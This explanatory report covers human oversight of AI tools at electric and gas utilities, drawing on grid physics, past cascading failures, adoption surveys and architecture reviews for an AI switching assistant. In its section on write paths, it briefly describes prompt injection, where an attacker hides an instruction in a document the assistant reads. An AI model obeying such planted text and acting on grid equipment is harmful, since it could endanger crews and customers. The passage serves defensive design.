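# Human Oversight of AI in Electric and Gas Utilities: System Reviews, Sandbox Testing, Decision Limits and Human Approval

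## How utilities operate and where they use AI

An electric or gas utility is a company or public body that delivers energy to homes and businesses through a network of wires or pipes. Many utilities now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, inspect equipment, advise control-room staff, answer customers and watch for cyberattacks. Human oversight of these tools means checking which systems a tool can access, testing it away from live equipment, limiting what it may do alone and having a person approve the rest. Some tools only produce a list for an engineer to read later, while others can change the flow of power within seconds on a network where one fault can cause another.

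### From the power plant or the gas well to the customer

Power plants, wind farms and solar farms generate electricity. Transformers then raise its voltage so that the lines can carry the same power with less current and lose less energy as heat. Transmission lines carry the electricity over long distances, often at more than 100,000 volts, to substations, where other transformers lower the voltage. Distribution lines, on poles or underground, carry it the last few miles. Power lines don't store electricity and batteries cover only a small part of demand, so generation has to match consumption from second to second.

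In much of the United States, independent companies own the power plants, a regional grid operator directs the transmission network and balances supply and demand, and a local utility owns the distribution lines and usually bills customers. In other regions, including most of the Southeast, one utility does all of this.

Gas travels from wells and processing plants through high-pressure transmission pipelines, pushed forward by compressor stations. At a "city gate" station, the pipeline company transfers the gas to the local gas utility. There, and at stations further downstream, mechanical devices called pressure regulators reduce the pressure to a level that the distribution mains under the streets can safely hold. A small service pipe runs from the main to each building. A shortage usually builds over hours because the pipeline holds a reserve of compressed gas, but excess pressure from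 a failed regulator can reach customers much sooner.

### The control room and its computers

Control room staff watch the network around the clock. The person on shift is called an operator at an electric utility and a controller at a gas utility. Both read measurements from remote sites, respond to alarms, open and close equipment from a distance, and direct the crews who do the work that can't be done remotely. After a storm, control room staff also decide which lines to restore first.

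The computers, networks and devices that monitor or control physical equipment are operational technology, or OT, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an ordinary office. Four systems come up repeatedly in what follows:

- **SCADA** (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the system through which a control room reads remote sensors and sends commands.
- An **energy management system** is the software that transmission operators run on top of SCADA. It estimates the state of the whole network from incomplete readings and calculates what would happen if a given line or power plant failed.
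- A **protective relay** measures current and voltage at one point and, on detecting a fault such as a short circuit, signals a breaker to open in a fraction of a second without asking anyone, so automatic action on the grid is much older than AI.
- A **customer billing system** holds accounts, meter readings, prices and payments. It is business IT, but where meters contain a remote switch, a wrong entry in it can end with a house losing power.

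### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model, which grew out of work on factory automation at Purdue University, to describe how these systems fit together. It sorts equipment into levels, from the devices that touch the physical process (level 0) up to the corporate network (level 5). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most useful account of where AI fits in these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with its Australian counterpart and security agencies from five other countries. The AI uses below follow the guidance, which treats levels 4 and 5 together; most of the utility examples are illustrations.

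| Level | Utility example | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | A pressure sensor on a gas main; the motor that turns a valve | The sensor supplies readings for training a predictive model |
| 1: local controllers | A remote terminal unit, the small computer that links a substation to the control room | A lightweight model on the controller flags abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and the operator's screens | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble in SCADA data and alerts the operator |
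| 3: site-wide supervision | A historian, the database that stores past readings | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, email, work orders | A language model or AI agent speeds up office work; other tools search IT and OT data for signs of an attack |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data the utility has exported from its OT network. This separation offers some protection, because a wrong answer on the business network has to pass through more steps before it can move a valve. But a tool's level is only a rough guide to what it can affect, since a tool on an office server may have a connection to the control system. The levels also fit utilities only loosely, because a utility's SCADA system may cover hundreds of substations,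 while a factory's may cover one building.

Staff also tend to be divided between IT and OT. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), 44% of utilities reported little or no collaboration between their IT and OT teams. One team can therefore buy a language model and use it with the other team's data without anyone understanding both the model and the data.

### Four kinds of tool

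"AI" covers software that works, and fails, in different ways. The oldest kind is **statistical forecasting**. A regression might estimate tomorrow's peak demand from the expected temperature, the day of the week and last week's peak. The engineer chooses the form of the equation and can read from it how many megawatts each extra degree adds, so when the forecast is wrong, someone can usually find out why.

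**Machine learning** does without most of that hand-built structure. The software adjusts a large number of internal values until its outputs match past examples. This lets it capture relationships too complex for a simple equation, such as how wind, humidity and tree growth together affect the chance of an outage, or what a damaged insulator looks like in a photograph. CISA warns that the reasoning behind the output may be hard to understand, which makes errors hard to diagnose. Accuracy can also fall when conditions no longer resemble the training data, a problem known as drift.

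A **large language model** (LLM) is a machine-learning model that responds to ordinary language. A utility might use one to answer a technician's question about a maintenance manual or to tell a customer when the power should return. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same question can produce different answers. This variation is tolerable in a draft email but is a serious defect in any system that must pass the same test more than once.

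An **AI agent** uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through other programs. Given a complaint about flickering lights, an agent could look up the account, check for nearby faults, open a work order and message a crew. Many agents contain an LLM, but their mistakes can have different consequences from those of an LLM used by itself, because an agent can act on a wrong answer before anyone has read it.

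### Who acts on the output

How much harm software could do depends on how it is used as well as what kind it is. A simple regression whose output goes straight to a power plant can be more dangerous than a complex language model that only drafts meeting notes.

Advisory AI only informs or recommends; a person or another system must act. POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*, an article by Andrew Bordine of the services firm Actalent, describes camera networks that send images to a model, which can detect a cracked utility pole before it interrupts service. A false alarm sends a crew on an unnecessary trip, while a missed crack leaves the pole in place until someone else notices the damage or the pole falls.

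Active AI changes equipment, accounts or security settings without a separate human action. National Grid Partners, the venture capital arm of the utility National Grid, gives an example from a UK pilot in December 2025. During simulated strain on the grid, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut a data centre's energy use by more than a third in under a minute, while protecting the centre's most critical computing work. The pilot was meant to show this speed, which leaves little time for a person to consider each reduction.

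Advice that goes to another system may get no human review. For example, a demand forecast is advice, but if the program that schedules power plants takes it in automatically, no one reads it before it affects which plants run. A utility that classifies the forecast as "advisory" has labelled it correctly but may still have overlooked this risk.

Software that can act may have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens, or a human on the loop, meaning that the software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR), a form of grid automation, can work either way. It identifies which section of a distribution line has failed, opens switches on either side of it and reconnects the healthy sections through a neighbouring line. A utility can require an operator to approve the switching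 plan first, or let the software carry it out while the operator watches, which restores service faster. FLISR often runs on fixed rules without machine learning, but the choice is the same for an AI tool.

Only 12% of utilities have fully deployed this kind of automation, according to T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'*. The article reports a survey of 141 North American industry professionals for S&C Electric, which makes grid equipment. Of those surveyed, 52% named capital cost as the biggest barrier, more than any other.

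Industry advice conflicts on what role a person should have in AI decisions. Bordine holds that a human should always make the final decision. Cisco claims in its report that scaling AI "requires shifting from human-in-the-loop workflows to machine-to-machine decisioning". Cisco sells the networks those machines would use to communicate, and its claim is about how to expand AI use and does not address whether the expansion is safe.

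### What utilities report using in 2026

Most of the adoption figures for 2026 come from companies with an interest in the results, because they invest in AI, sell equipment for it or advise on it. The figures are based on surveys of employees, and nobody inspected the systems. They are still worth reading if one checks who answered and what they were asked.

National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026) covered 134 innovation leaders at US utilities between May 20 and July 7. Of these, 78% said they were deploying or operationalizing at least one AI application "to manage interconnection demand", meaning requests to connect to the grid, which now come mainly from data centres. This figure does not measure AI use in general, and innovation leaders are the people in a utility most likely to have a project under way. National Grid Partners also has a financial interest in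 the result, since it owns part of Emerald AI and announced investments in two more AI-related start-ups in the press release that announced the survey results. For innovation projects of all kinds, the survey found that 84% of organisations take more than a year to get from pilot to full rollout, up from 66% in 2024.

Deloitte, which sells consulting to utilities, surveyed 60 US investor-owned electric utilities in April 2026, with one respondent from each. All of them were piloting or deploying "traditional" AI, which included machine learning, predictive models and optimisation algorithms. This definition is so broad that a utility could qualify with forecasting software it has run for years. The shares were lower for newer kinds of AI: 68% for generative AI, which produces text, images or code; 42% for "physical" AI, such as drones and robots; and 38% for agents. Deployment was highest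 in equipment inspection, early fault detection and outage management.

A survey by S&P Global (2026), which covered oil and gas companies as well as utilities, produced a different ranking. In that survey, 35% of respondents called generative AI "fully integrated" across their organisation and 27% said the same of agentic AI, compared with only 23% for pattern recognition. The two surveys may not contradict each other, because an office assistant can spread to every department, while a model that reads pipeline sensors is used in only one, however important it is there. But S&P Global's 27% with fully integrated agents is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's finding that only 38% are even piloting them, and respondents may well mean different things by "agent".

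Cisco reports that 62% of utilities deploy AI at scale, based on a survey of more than 175 decision-makers in 19 countries. This figure combines the 17% with mature deployments and the 45% with broad deployment across several sites. Over the next five years, 48% planned to use AI for customer engagement and energy-efficiency programmes, 47% for cybersecurity and 46% for outage detection and response. Reported adoption can be lower outside these mostly Western samples. Down To Earth's *AI adoption in India's power generation sector to rise 65 per cent* cites a think-tank survey in which about 35% of Indian generation companies had adopted AI in their core operations.

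The sources suggest that utilities use AI more to inform people than to control equipment. *Market Insight*, by Verdantix, an analyst firm that sells research on grid technology, describes adoption as accelerating in forecasting, asset intelligence and system planning but limited in real-time autonomous control. AI use may soon spread to the control room. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. AI use in gas utilities is harder to judge because Deloitte surveyed only electric utilities and S&P Global grouped utilities with oil and gas producers, so none of these figures covers gas distribution companies separately.

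Regulators do not know the full extent of AI use either. New York did not order its utilities to file reports on their AI until September 2026, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The next month, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel asked for a review covering electric, gas and water systems (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026). Tong's office knows that the state's utilities have used AI, but the extent of that use is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

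Even a complete list of a utility's AI tools might not give a regulator what it needs. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes one expert as saying that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a measurement, but if it is right, many utilities could name the tools they run and still be unable to explain a particular mistake.

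## How one error becomes a cascading failure

An AI tool's mistake can do more damage on a power grid than in most businesses, because when one line fails, neighbouring lines have to carry its load as well as their own. If they can't, they fail too, and the load shifts to other lines. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and it is the main reason to limit what a tool may do before someone has checked its work.

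### Three lines and one fault

Suppose three identical transmission lines connect a group of power plants to a city. Each line has a rating of 400 MW, the most it can carry continuously without overheating. Each carries 300 MW, so the city receives 900 MW. Then a branch falls on one line, and a protective relay disconnects, or "trips", that line. The city is still using 900 MW, so the other two lines now carry 450 MW each.

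According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), electricity divides among all available paths, with more flowing where the impedance (the opposition to the current) is lower. Operators generally don't choose its route, because equipment that could steer it is too expensive for general use.

An overloaded line usually fails gradually. As it heats up, the metal expands and the line sags until it comes too close to a tree and short-circuits. If the second line trips this way, the third has to carry all 900 MW, more than twice its rating, and will soon trip as well. The city then loses its entire supply, although nothing is wrong with the power plants.

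| Lines in service | Load on each line if the city uses 900 MW | Load on each line if the city uses 800 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 MW (75% of rating) | 267 MW (67%) |
| 2 | 450 MW (113%) | 400 MW (100%) |
| 1 | 900 MW (225%) | 800 MW (200%) |

Every relay in this example works correctly. A relay protects one piece of equipment from damage and has no information about what neighbouring equipment can withstand. Power plants have similar protection and disconnect when the voltage or frequency goes too far out of range, so a disturbance can spread through them as well as through the lines.

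### The N-1 rule

Grid operators guard against cascades with the N-1 rule: the system must be able to survive the loss of any one element, including the most important line or generator. The 900 MW in the example breaks this rule even though no line is above 75% of its rating. The most the three lines can deliver under the rule is 800 MW, because the loss of one then leaves 400 MW on each of the others. (Real lines also have a higher emergency rating for short periods, which would raise the figure somewhat.)

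The rule applies again after something fails. In 2003, policy at NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, required operators to prepare for the next loss within 30 minutes. With two lines left, they would have to cut the flow from 800 MW to 400 MW so that either line could carry it all alone. They could do this by running more generation inside the city and less outside it. If that weren't enough, they would have to disconnect some customers (load shedding).

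Because no meter can measure whether a grid meets the N-1 rule, the energy management system calculates this by removing each element in turn from a model of the grid, a procedure called contingency analysis. If the model is wrong, the result can be wrong without any visible sign.

A wrong line rating can start a cascading failure. If the database lists each line at 450 MW instead of 400 MW, the software will approve the 900 MW flow, and operators will see three lines at two-thirds of their listed limit. An engineer might have typed the wrong number, or an AI tool that estimates ratings from the weather might have predicted a cooling wind that didn't occur. Either way, operators may not discover the error until a fault causes an overload.

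An outdated model can have the same effect. Suppose a fourth line is out of service for repairs, but the model still counts it. The software calculates that losing one line would leave three to share the load at 300 MW each, when it would actually leave two at 450 MW each. In this case, measured flows would differ from the model's, which gives engineers a chance to notice the error. But the mismatch can also prevent the state estimator, the part of the energy management system that tracks the grid's condition, from producing a result.

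The four events that follow involve ordinary software, mechanical equipment and human decisions. AI caused none of them, but an AI tool with bad data or too much freedom could fail in much the same ways.

### August 2003: operators who did not know their alarms had failed

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places had no power for four days. The trouble began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

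At 1:31 p.m. FirstEnergy lost a generator, Eastlake 5. Its staff did not routinely run contingency analyses and did not run one after this loss. At 2:02 p.m. a line belonging to another Ohio utility touched a tree and tripped. The loss of the line helped to disable the state estimator at MISO, the regional organisation responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's grid and others, although the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that it had no significant effect on power flows in FirstEnergy's area. MISO could not fully identify FirstEnergy's condition until 4:04 p.m., when it was almost too late to act.

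FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. Control-room staff depend on alarms because nobody can watch every reading on a large grid. The system did not alert operators that its alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean that nothing had changed. At 2:41 p.m. the server running the alarm software failed. The stalled software moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading.

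The company's IT staff knew about the server failures because the servers had paged them automatically. They restarted the main server at 3:08 p.m. and believed they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff did not check with the control room.

People outside FirstEnergy had better information than its operators. At 2:32 p.m. the neighbouring utility AEP called about a FirstEnergy line that had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of it. Its operators relied on their outdated data and discounted what callers told them. At 3:05 p.m. the major Harding-Chamberlin line failed without their knowledge, and their system no longer met the N-1 rule. Two more major lines failed within the hour, and the smaller lines around them began to fail too.

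The failures then spread much faster. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Darkness Falls*, Pennsylvania's grid separated within six seconds of a failure at 4:10:38 p.m., New England's within a minute, and the cascade was essentially complete by 4:13 p.m.

FirstEnergy's operators therefore had about an hour when they might have stopped the blackout, and almost no time after that. Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), told reporters that disconnecting 1,500 MW in northern Ohio would have kept it "a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. That is about 2.4% of the demand eventually lost. But operators who believe the grid is healthy don't disconnect thousands of customers.

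NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. This is fair, since someone could have arranged for a warning when the alarms stopped. But the operators that afternoon were present, trained and responsible for the grid, and bad information still made their oversight almost worthless. An AI monitoring tool creates the same risk if operators can't tell its failure from a period without problems.

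### September 2018: a gas regulator that measured the wrong pipe

One mistake can also cause many failures in a gas network, as happened in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts on September 13, 2018. Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron main that supplied homes at low pressure. The regulators that kept the pressure low measured it through small pipes called sensing lines. The sensing lines were still attached to the old main when workers took it out of service.

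When pressure fell in the abandoned pipe, the pressure regulators let in more gas, as they would after any drop, but the gas went into the mains still supplying customers. NBC Boston (2019) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates pipeline accidents, blamed "weak engineering management", which allowed the company to abandon the main before moving the sensing lines. The NTSB also found that the system lacked adequate protection against excess pressure.

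Explosions and fires began at about 4:00 p.m., according to NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018). They damaged 131 buildings, including five destroyed homes. One person died and 22 people, including three firefighters, went to the hospital, according to NTSB's *Overpressurized Gas Distribution System Caused Explosions, Fires* (2019).

The company's control room received high-pressure alarms, unlike FirstEnergy's, but the controller had no way to close the valves from there and had to pass the warning to staff in the field. The company shut down the regulator station at around 4:30 p.m., according to NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires, in Merrimack Valley* (2019). Good information was not much use to a person who couldn't act on it. (Delay in shutting off gas also worsened the 2010 San Bruno pipeline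 rupture, which the section on gas operations covers.)

In the accident, a single omission in the plans for one construction project put too much pressure into many buildings at once, without a chain of overloads, because the same mains supplied them all. ENR's *Mass. Gas Leak Follows NTSB Final Report, Call for Reforms* (2019) reported that the NTSB asked regulators to require protection "that cannot be defeated by a single operator error or equipment failure". Such a requirement would be close to an N-1 rule for gas pressure.

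Such protection has to be independent of the failure it guards against. A second regulator that measures pressure in the same abandoned pipe will make the same error as the first, just as FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stalled alarm program along with its fault. A utility that installs one AI model at fifty stations has a similar weakness, and checking the model with a second copy of itself would not remove it.

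### February 2021: gas and electricity disable each other

During the Texas freeze of February 2021, failures spread between the gas and electric networks. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, had an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity out of service for more than two consecutive days. That was nearly half of its record winter demand of 69,871 MW, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

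To prevent the grid from collapsing, operators in Texas and neighbouring states disconnected 23,418 MW of demand, the largest deliberate cut in US history. ERCOT ordered about 20,000 MW of it. The cuts left more than 4.5 million Texans without electricity, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021).

Many Texas power plants burn gas, and much of the equipment that produces gas runs on electricity. NBC DFW reported that the federal inquiry named fuel shortages at gas-fired plants as the second leading cause of the outages. Many plants couldn't get enough gas at a high enough pressure. Some gas producers had shut down because the emergency power cuts also reached them. Cutting their power saved a little electricity but reduced the fuel available to generate more, which could make further cuts necessary.

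Operators had much more time here than in Ohio. They saw the shortage and responded by hand, and the grid did not collapse. But disconnecting a circuit safely requires knowing which gas wells and compressors depend on it, and that information may belong to another company. An AI tool that chose circuits faster but lacked this information would make the same mistake sooner.

FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) quotes NERC's president, Jim Robb, as saying that the inquiry showed a need for "substantially better coordination" between the gas and electric systems. If a utility tests a power-cutting tool on a model of the electric grid alone, the tool could wrongly pass.

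### April 2025: a collapse too fast for people

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people, lost all power. The last supplies returned after about 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), an account by UK energy researchers. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the event as the first blackout of its kind in Europe, in which the voltage rose too high.

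High voltage can also cause a cascade, through different physics from that of the three overloaded lines. In an alternating-current grid, reactive power builds and maintains the electric and magnetic fields in equipment. Lightly loaded lines produce it, generators can absorb it, and a surplus raises the voltage. If the voltage rises above a generator's safety setting, the generator disconnects and stops absorbing reactive power. The voltage then rises further, and the next generator disconnects.

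Voltages in Spain had varied noticeably since 10:30 a.m. Around midday, operators used agreed measures to calm oscillations, or swings of power across the grid. The measures worked but also raised the voltage, which was still within permitted limits. Spain allowed up to 435,000 volts on its main network (Portugal allowed 420,000), which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect. Many renewable plants had controls that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants provided less voltage control than the rules required. Many safety settings also differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

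The collapse itself took less than half a minute:

- **12:32:57:** generators producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada.
- **12:33:16:** another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz.
- **12:33:17:** a further 928 MW disconnected across five provinces.
- **12:33:19:** Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
- **12:33:21:** the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.
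- **12:33:24:** the last connection, a direct-current line to France, failed, according to Power Magazine.

The separation from the European grid came 24 seconds after the first of these disconnections and five seconds after the second. Digital Substation counts from an earlier point and puts the whole cascade at about 90 seconds, but even that gives people very little time to recognise an unfamiliar failure, agree on a response and carry it out.

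Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, large coils built for this purpose, was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage down. Because the reactors had to be switched by hand, operators could not connect the rest in time.

Automation alone would not necessarily have saved the grid. Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers does not lower a voltage that is too high. Automatic settings also made generators disconnect. An AI tool with authority to act in seconds would have helped only if its designers had anticipated this kind of failure, and no such failure had occurred in Europe before.

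People could have done more in the two hours before the collapse, or in the years when engineers chose the voltage limits and safety settings. When decisions must be made in seconds, human oversight has to come beforehand. The time-budget test in the section on decision limits is based on this principle.

### RAND's simulation of a grid with many AI users

The four events provide little evidence about what would happen if many companies on the same grid used AI at once. Tapia, a researcher at the think tank RAND, simulated this scenario with Colbert-Kelley and four other co-authors. Their working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025), found that overall performance could fall as AI use spread.

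The paper adapts a mathematical game from 2020 with two types of player. Generators decide how much power to produce and try to keep their costs down. Load aggregators, which manage demand for groups of customers, decide how much to consume and benefit from consuming more. All players incur a large penalty when production and consumption don't match. The paper calls the players "operators", but they are companies making supply and demand decisions, not people in a control room.

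In each round the program picks one player at random to change its decision. A player usually chooses the option with the best payoff but occasionally chooses a worse one. The probability of choosing option *a* is

exp(*T* × payoff of *a*) ÷ the sum of exp(*T* × payoff) over all available options,

where a higher *T* makes the best option more likely. In the main experiment, "AI-enabled" players could choose from every possible option, while the others could choose only options close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each type, and also tried six players of only one type. They ran each arrangement 50 times for 1,000 rounds.

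With one AI user of each type, performance improved slowly. With three, it improved faster and stayed fairly stable. With six or more, it improved faster still, but a growing number of runs then dropped towards a much worse result because of occasional bad choices. A player with every option open could change production or consumption so much that the next players often couldn't compensate. Players without AI also made mistakes, but these were small enough for others to correct. The paper concludes that the system performs well "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold".

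The researchers also modelled three other benefits of AI: faster decisions, more reliable communications and a better chance of choosing the best option. None of these caused a similar drop. The danger came from the range of actions a player could take, and it disappeared when the researchers limited AI users to small changes. However, those runs settled at a lower level than the average of the runs with only a few unrestricted AI users.

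The study is a weak basis for predictions about a real grid. It contains no AI model, only players with a wider choice of actions. It has no lines that can overload, so it cannot produce a cascade like the one in Ohio. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce the results of the original game, and their version sometimes fell to the worse result even before they added any difference between AI users and others. They describe the work as exploratory, and it has not had formal peer review. RAND's article for general readers describes the model less carefully, as "a working power grid".

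Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, or restricting AI to less critical roles. Their simulation doesn't test oversight, because no player in it reviews or approves another's decision. It better supports limiting how large a change an AI tool can make in one step.

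## Reviewing what an AI tool can reach before it is approved

A utility can't limit what an AI tool does until it knows what the tool can reach. In an architecture review before approval, reviewers examine what data the tool receives, which systems it can change and what depends on the tool. They check its actual connections and permissions, because a tool described as "advisory" may still have a login that can open a breaker.

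Suppose an electric utility wants a language-model assistant that drafts switching orders. A switching order is a numbered list of steps for taking a line out of service so a crew can work on it: open the breakers at both ends, check that the line is dead, connect it to the ground, and later reverse the steps. A missing step can put live voltage on a line that someone is touching. At first the assistant can only read copies of network diagrams, equipment records and past orders, and an engineer checks each draft before an operator carries it out. A year later, the vendor offers an upgrade that connects the assistant to SCADA, so it can see current switch positions and enter the steps as commands.

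### Two guides to the review

Much of the advice on such reviews comes from two documents. One is the joint guidance from CISA and its partners, published on December 3, 2025, which has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, its secure development and the training that staff need.
2. Consider AI use in OT, including the business case, the data, the vendors and the fit with older equipment.
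3. Establish governance and assurance, so that people know their responsibilities and test the system thoroughly.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that staff can detect a failure and keep the process running safely.

The guidance is voluntary, and several companies that sell security products contributed to it. It offers expert advice but does not measure which precautions work best.

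The other document, *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It describes COGNITO, a five-step method for electric utilities. A utility identifies a business need, matches it to a type of AI tool, checks its own readiness, plans the project and chooses safeguards.

Together, the two documents support a six-step architecture review, though neither presents it as a single procedure. The steps are to list the tool and what depends on it, draw the data flows, mark the paths that can change something, find shared dependencies, name an owner, and decide whether to approve the tool. CISA advises utilities to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need. For routine switching, well-checked templates might be enough.

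### The tool and what depends on it

CISA recommends an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. The switching assistant's components include the language model, the cloud service that runs it, the store of past orders and the program that displays the drafts.

The systems and people that depend on the tool are easier to overlook. The outage calendar may take dates from the tool's draft switching orders, and a training course may use them as examples. Engineers can also become dependent on the tool, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. If nobody at the utility has written a switching order from scratch for two years, going back to manual work will be harder than planned.

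For each person or system that depends on the tool, reviewers can ask what would happen if the tool were unavailable, wrong or too slow, the three types of failure that Jones and colleagues use. If an assistant is unavailable, engineers lose time. A wrong draft is more dangerous because it can look just like a correct one.

### Data flows and standing access

Reviewers next diagram every flow of data into and out of the tool, noting where the data is stored and who can read it. The direction of each connection matters because, if the tool fetches data from the control network, the utility has to allow requests into that network, and an attacker who takes over the tool can use the same route.

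CISA recommends that the OT network push data out instead, so the AI tool has no standing access. An intermediary system, or broker, can also handle the transfer. Only the readings or summaries the tool needs should leave the OT network. Where data goes to the business network, CISA recommends one-way transfers and "audited staging buffers", which are holding areas with a record of what passes through them. For the switching assistant, a program inside the control network could copy the network diagram and switch positions to a holding server every night. The assistant would read the copy and have no route back to SCADA.

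The drawback is that the copy can be out of date. If an operator opens a switch at 9 a.m., the copy from midnight still shows it closed, and a switching order based on that copy may be dangerous. Copying more often reduces the problem, but the operator still has to check the order against the live screen before starting.

This arrangement also moves sensitive information out of the most protected network. The assistant needs network diagrams and operating sequences, which CISA prioritizes protecting and which remain useful to attackers for a long time. Voltage and pressure readings go out of date sooner, but a model trained on them may retain them. The review should therefore establish whether the vendor can store the utility's data, train on it or send it abroad.

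Finding such problems early can save a project. Jones and colleagues describe an unnamed utility that wanted to use AI to help plan power-plant outages. In a readiness check, the utility found that its data was scattered across several systems in inconsistent formats, and that company agreements did not authorise the ChatGPT-based approach it had planned. It switched to an approved Microsoft service before anyone wrote code. Outsiders can't verify the account because the utility is anonymous, but a review on paper can catch both kinds of problem with little effort.

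### Paths that can change something

The reviewers then mark every path by which the tool could write to equipment, accounts or settings. A connection to SCADA is the obvious one. A switching assistant might also have less obvious paths:

- If it uses an engineer's login, it can do whatever that engineer can do.
- If it can correct the network model, it can change the line ratings that contingency analysis relies on.
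- If a work-management program sends every document marked "final" to a crew, the assistant can start physical work by changing a label.
- If the vendor has a remote maintenance connection, the vendor may be able to give the assistant new permissions.

The utility has to close these paths outside the model, through network rules and an account without write permission. Telling the model never to operate equipment would not close them, because the model may make a mistake or an attacker may hide a contrary instruction in a document it reads (prompt injection, which the cybersecurity section covers). CISA also recommends logging the AI under an identity separate from those of staff and ordinary machines, which would help investigators work out who or what changed a setting.

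Reviewers should test whether the assistant's account can send commands, even if the vendor of the SCADA upgrade promises that the assistant will only prepare them for an operator to send. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) applies similar reasoning to control centres. It accepts a new definition under which a transmission line owner has a control centre if it is capable of controlling equipment at two or more locations through SCADA. NERC proposed this wording because companies had confused control with authority.

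### Shared dependencies

Tools that seem independent may fail together. A second AI tool that checks the assistant's drafts should run on a different model, or it may repeat the assistant's error, as FirstEnergy's backup server did. If the software that sends outage messages to customers used the same cloud service as the assistant, one cloud failure during a storm would disable both when staff need them most.

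A utility can find these connections with a simple table. For each AI tool, it records the model, cloud provider, data source, login system and network link, then looks for entries shared by more than one tool. Any process that depends on a shared entry needs a fallback that doesn't use it. The utility may have to ask its vendors for this information, since two companies can sell different products built on the same model.

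North American rules are beginning to address part of this problem. According to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, revised standards will require utilities to identify and track "Shared Cyber Infrastructure". The term concerns equipment that runs several virtual computers at once. A utility would have to track shared AI models in the same way on its own initiative.

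### AI inside a vendor's product

A utility can acquire AI without setting out to buy it. Some control devices now include AI, according to CISA, and it may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises utilities to seek the following from vendors:

- explicit details of the AI features in each product;
- a software bill of materials, which lists a product's software components, and information on where its AI models come from and where they run;
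- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- a policy on whether the vendor may train models on the utility's data, and on how and where that data is sent, encrypted and stored;
- a version that runs on the utility's premises, or at least without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud;
- conditions for enabling and disabling AI features, with control in the hands of the operator.

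In CISA's guidance, "operator" usually means the company that runs the infrastructure. The utility therefore still has to decide who in its control room can disable the AI at 3 a.m., and to make sure that this person can do it without calling the vendor. It also needs to know what will remain. A device that returns to fixed settings is still useful, while one that stops working may be as dangerous as the faulty AI. (The section on decision limits covers fallback.)

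These terms are easier to obtain before a purchase than after, and a small utility may have little power to insist on them. If the vendor refuses, reviewers can treat the undisclosed features as a reason to isolate or reject the product.

### NERC's 15-minute test

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory cybersecurity rules for the bulk electric system, which consists mainly of transmission lines and larger power plants. Under NERC's general definition, the rules cover a computer or other device if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes.

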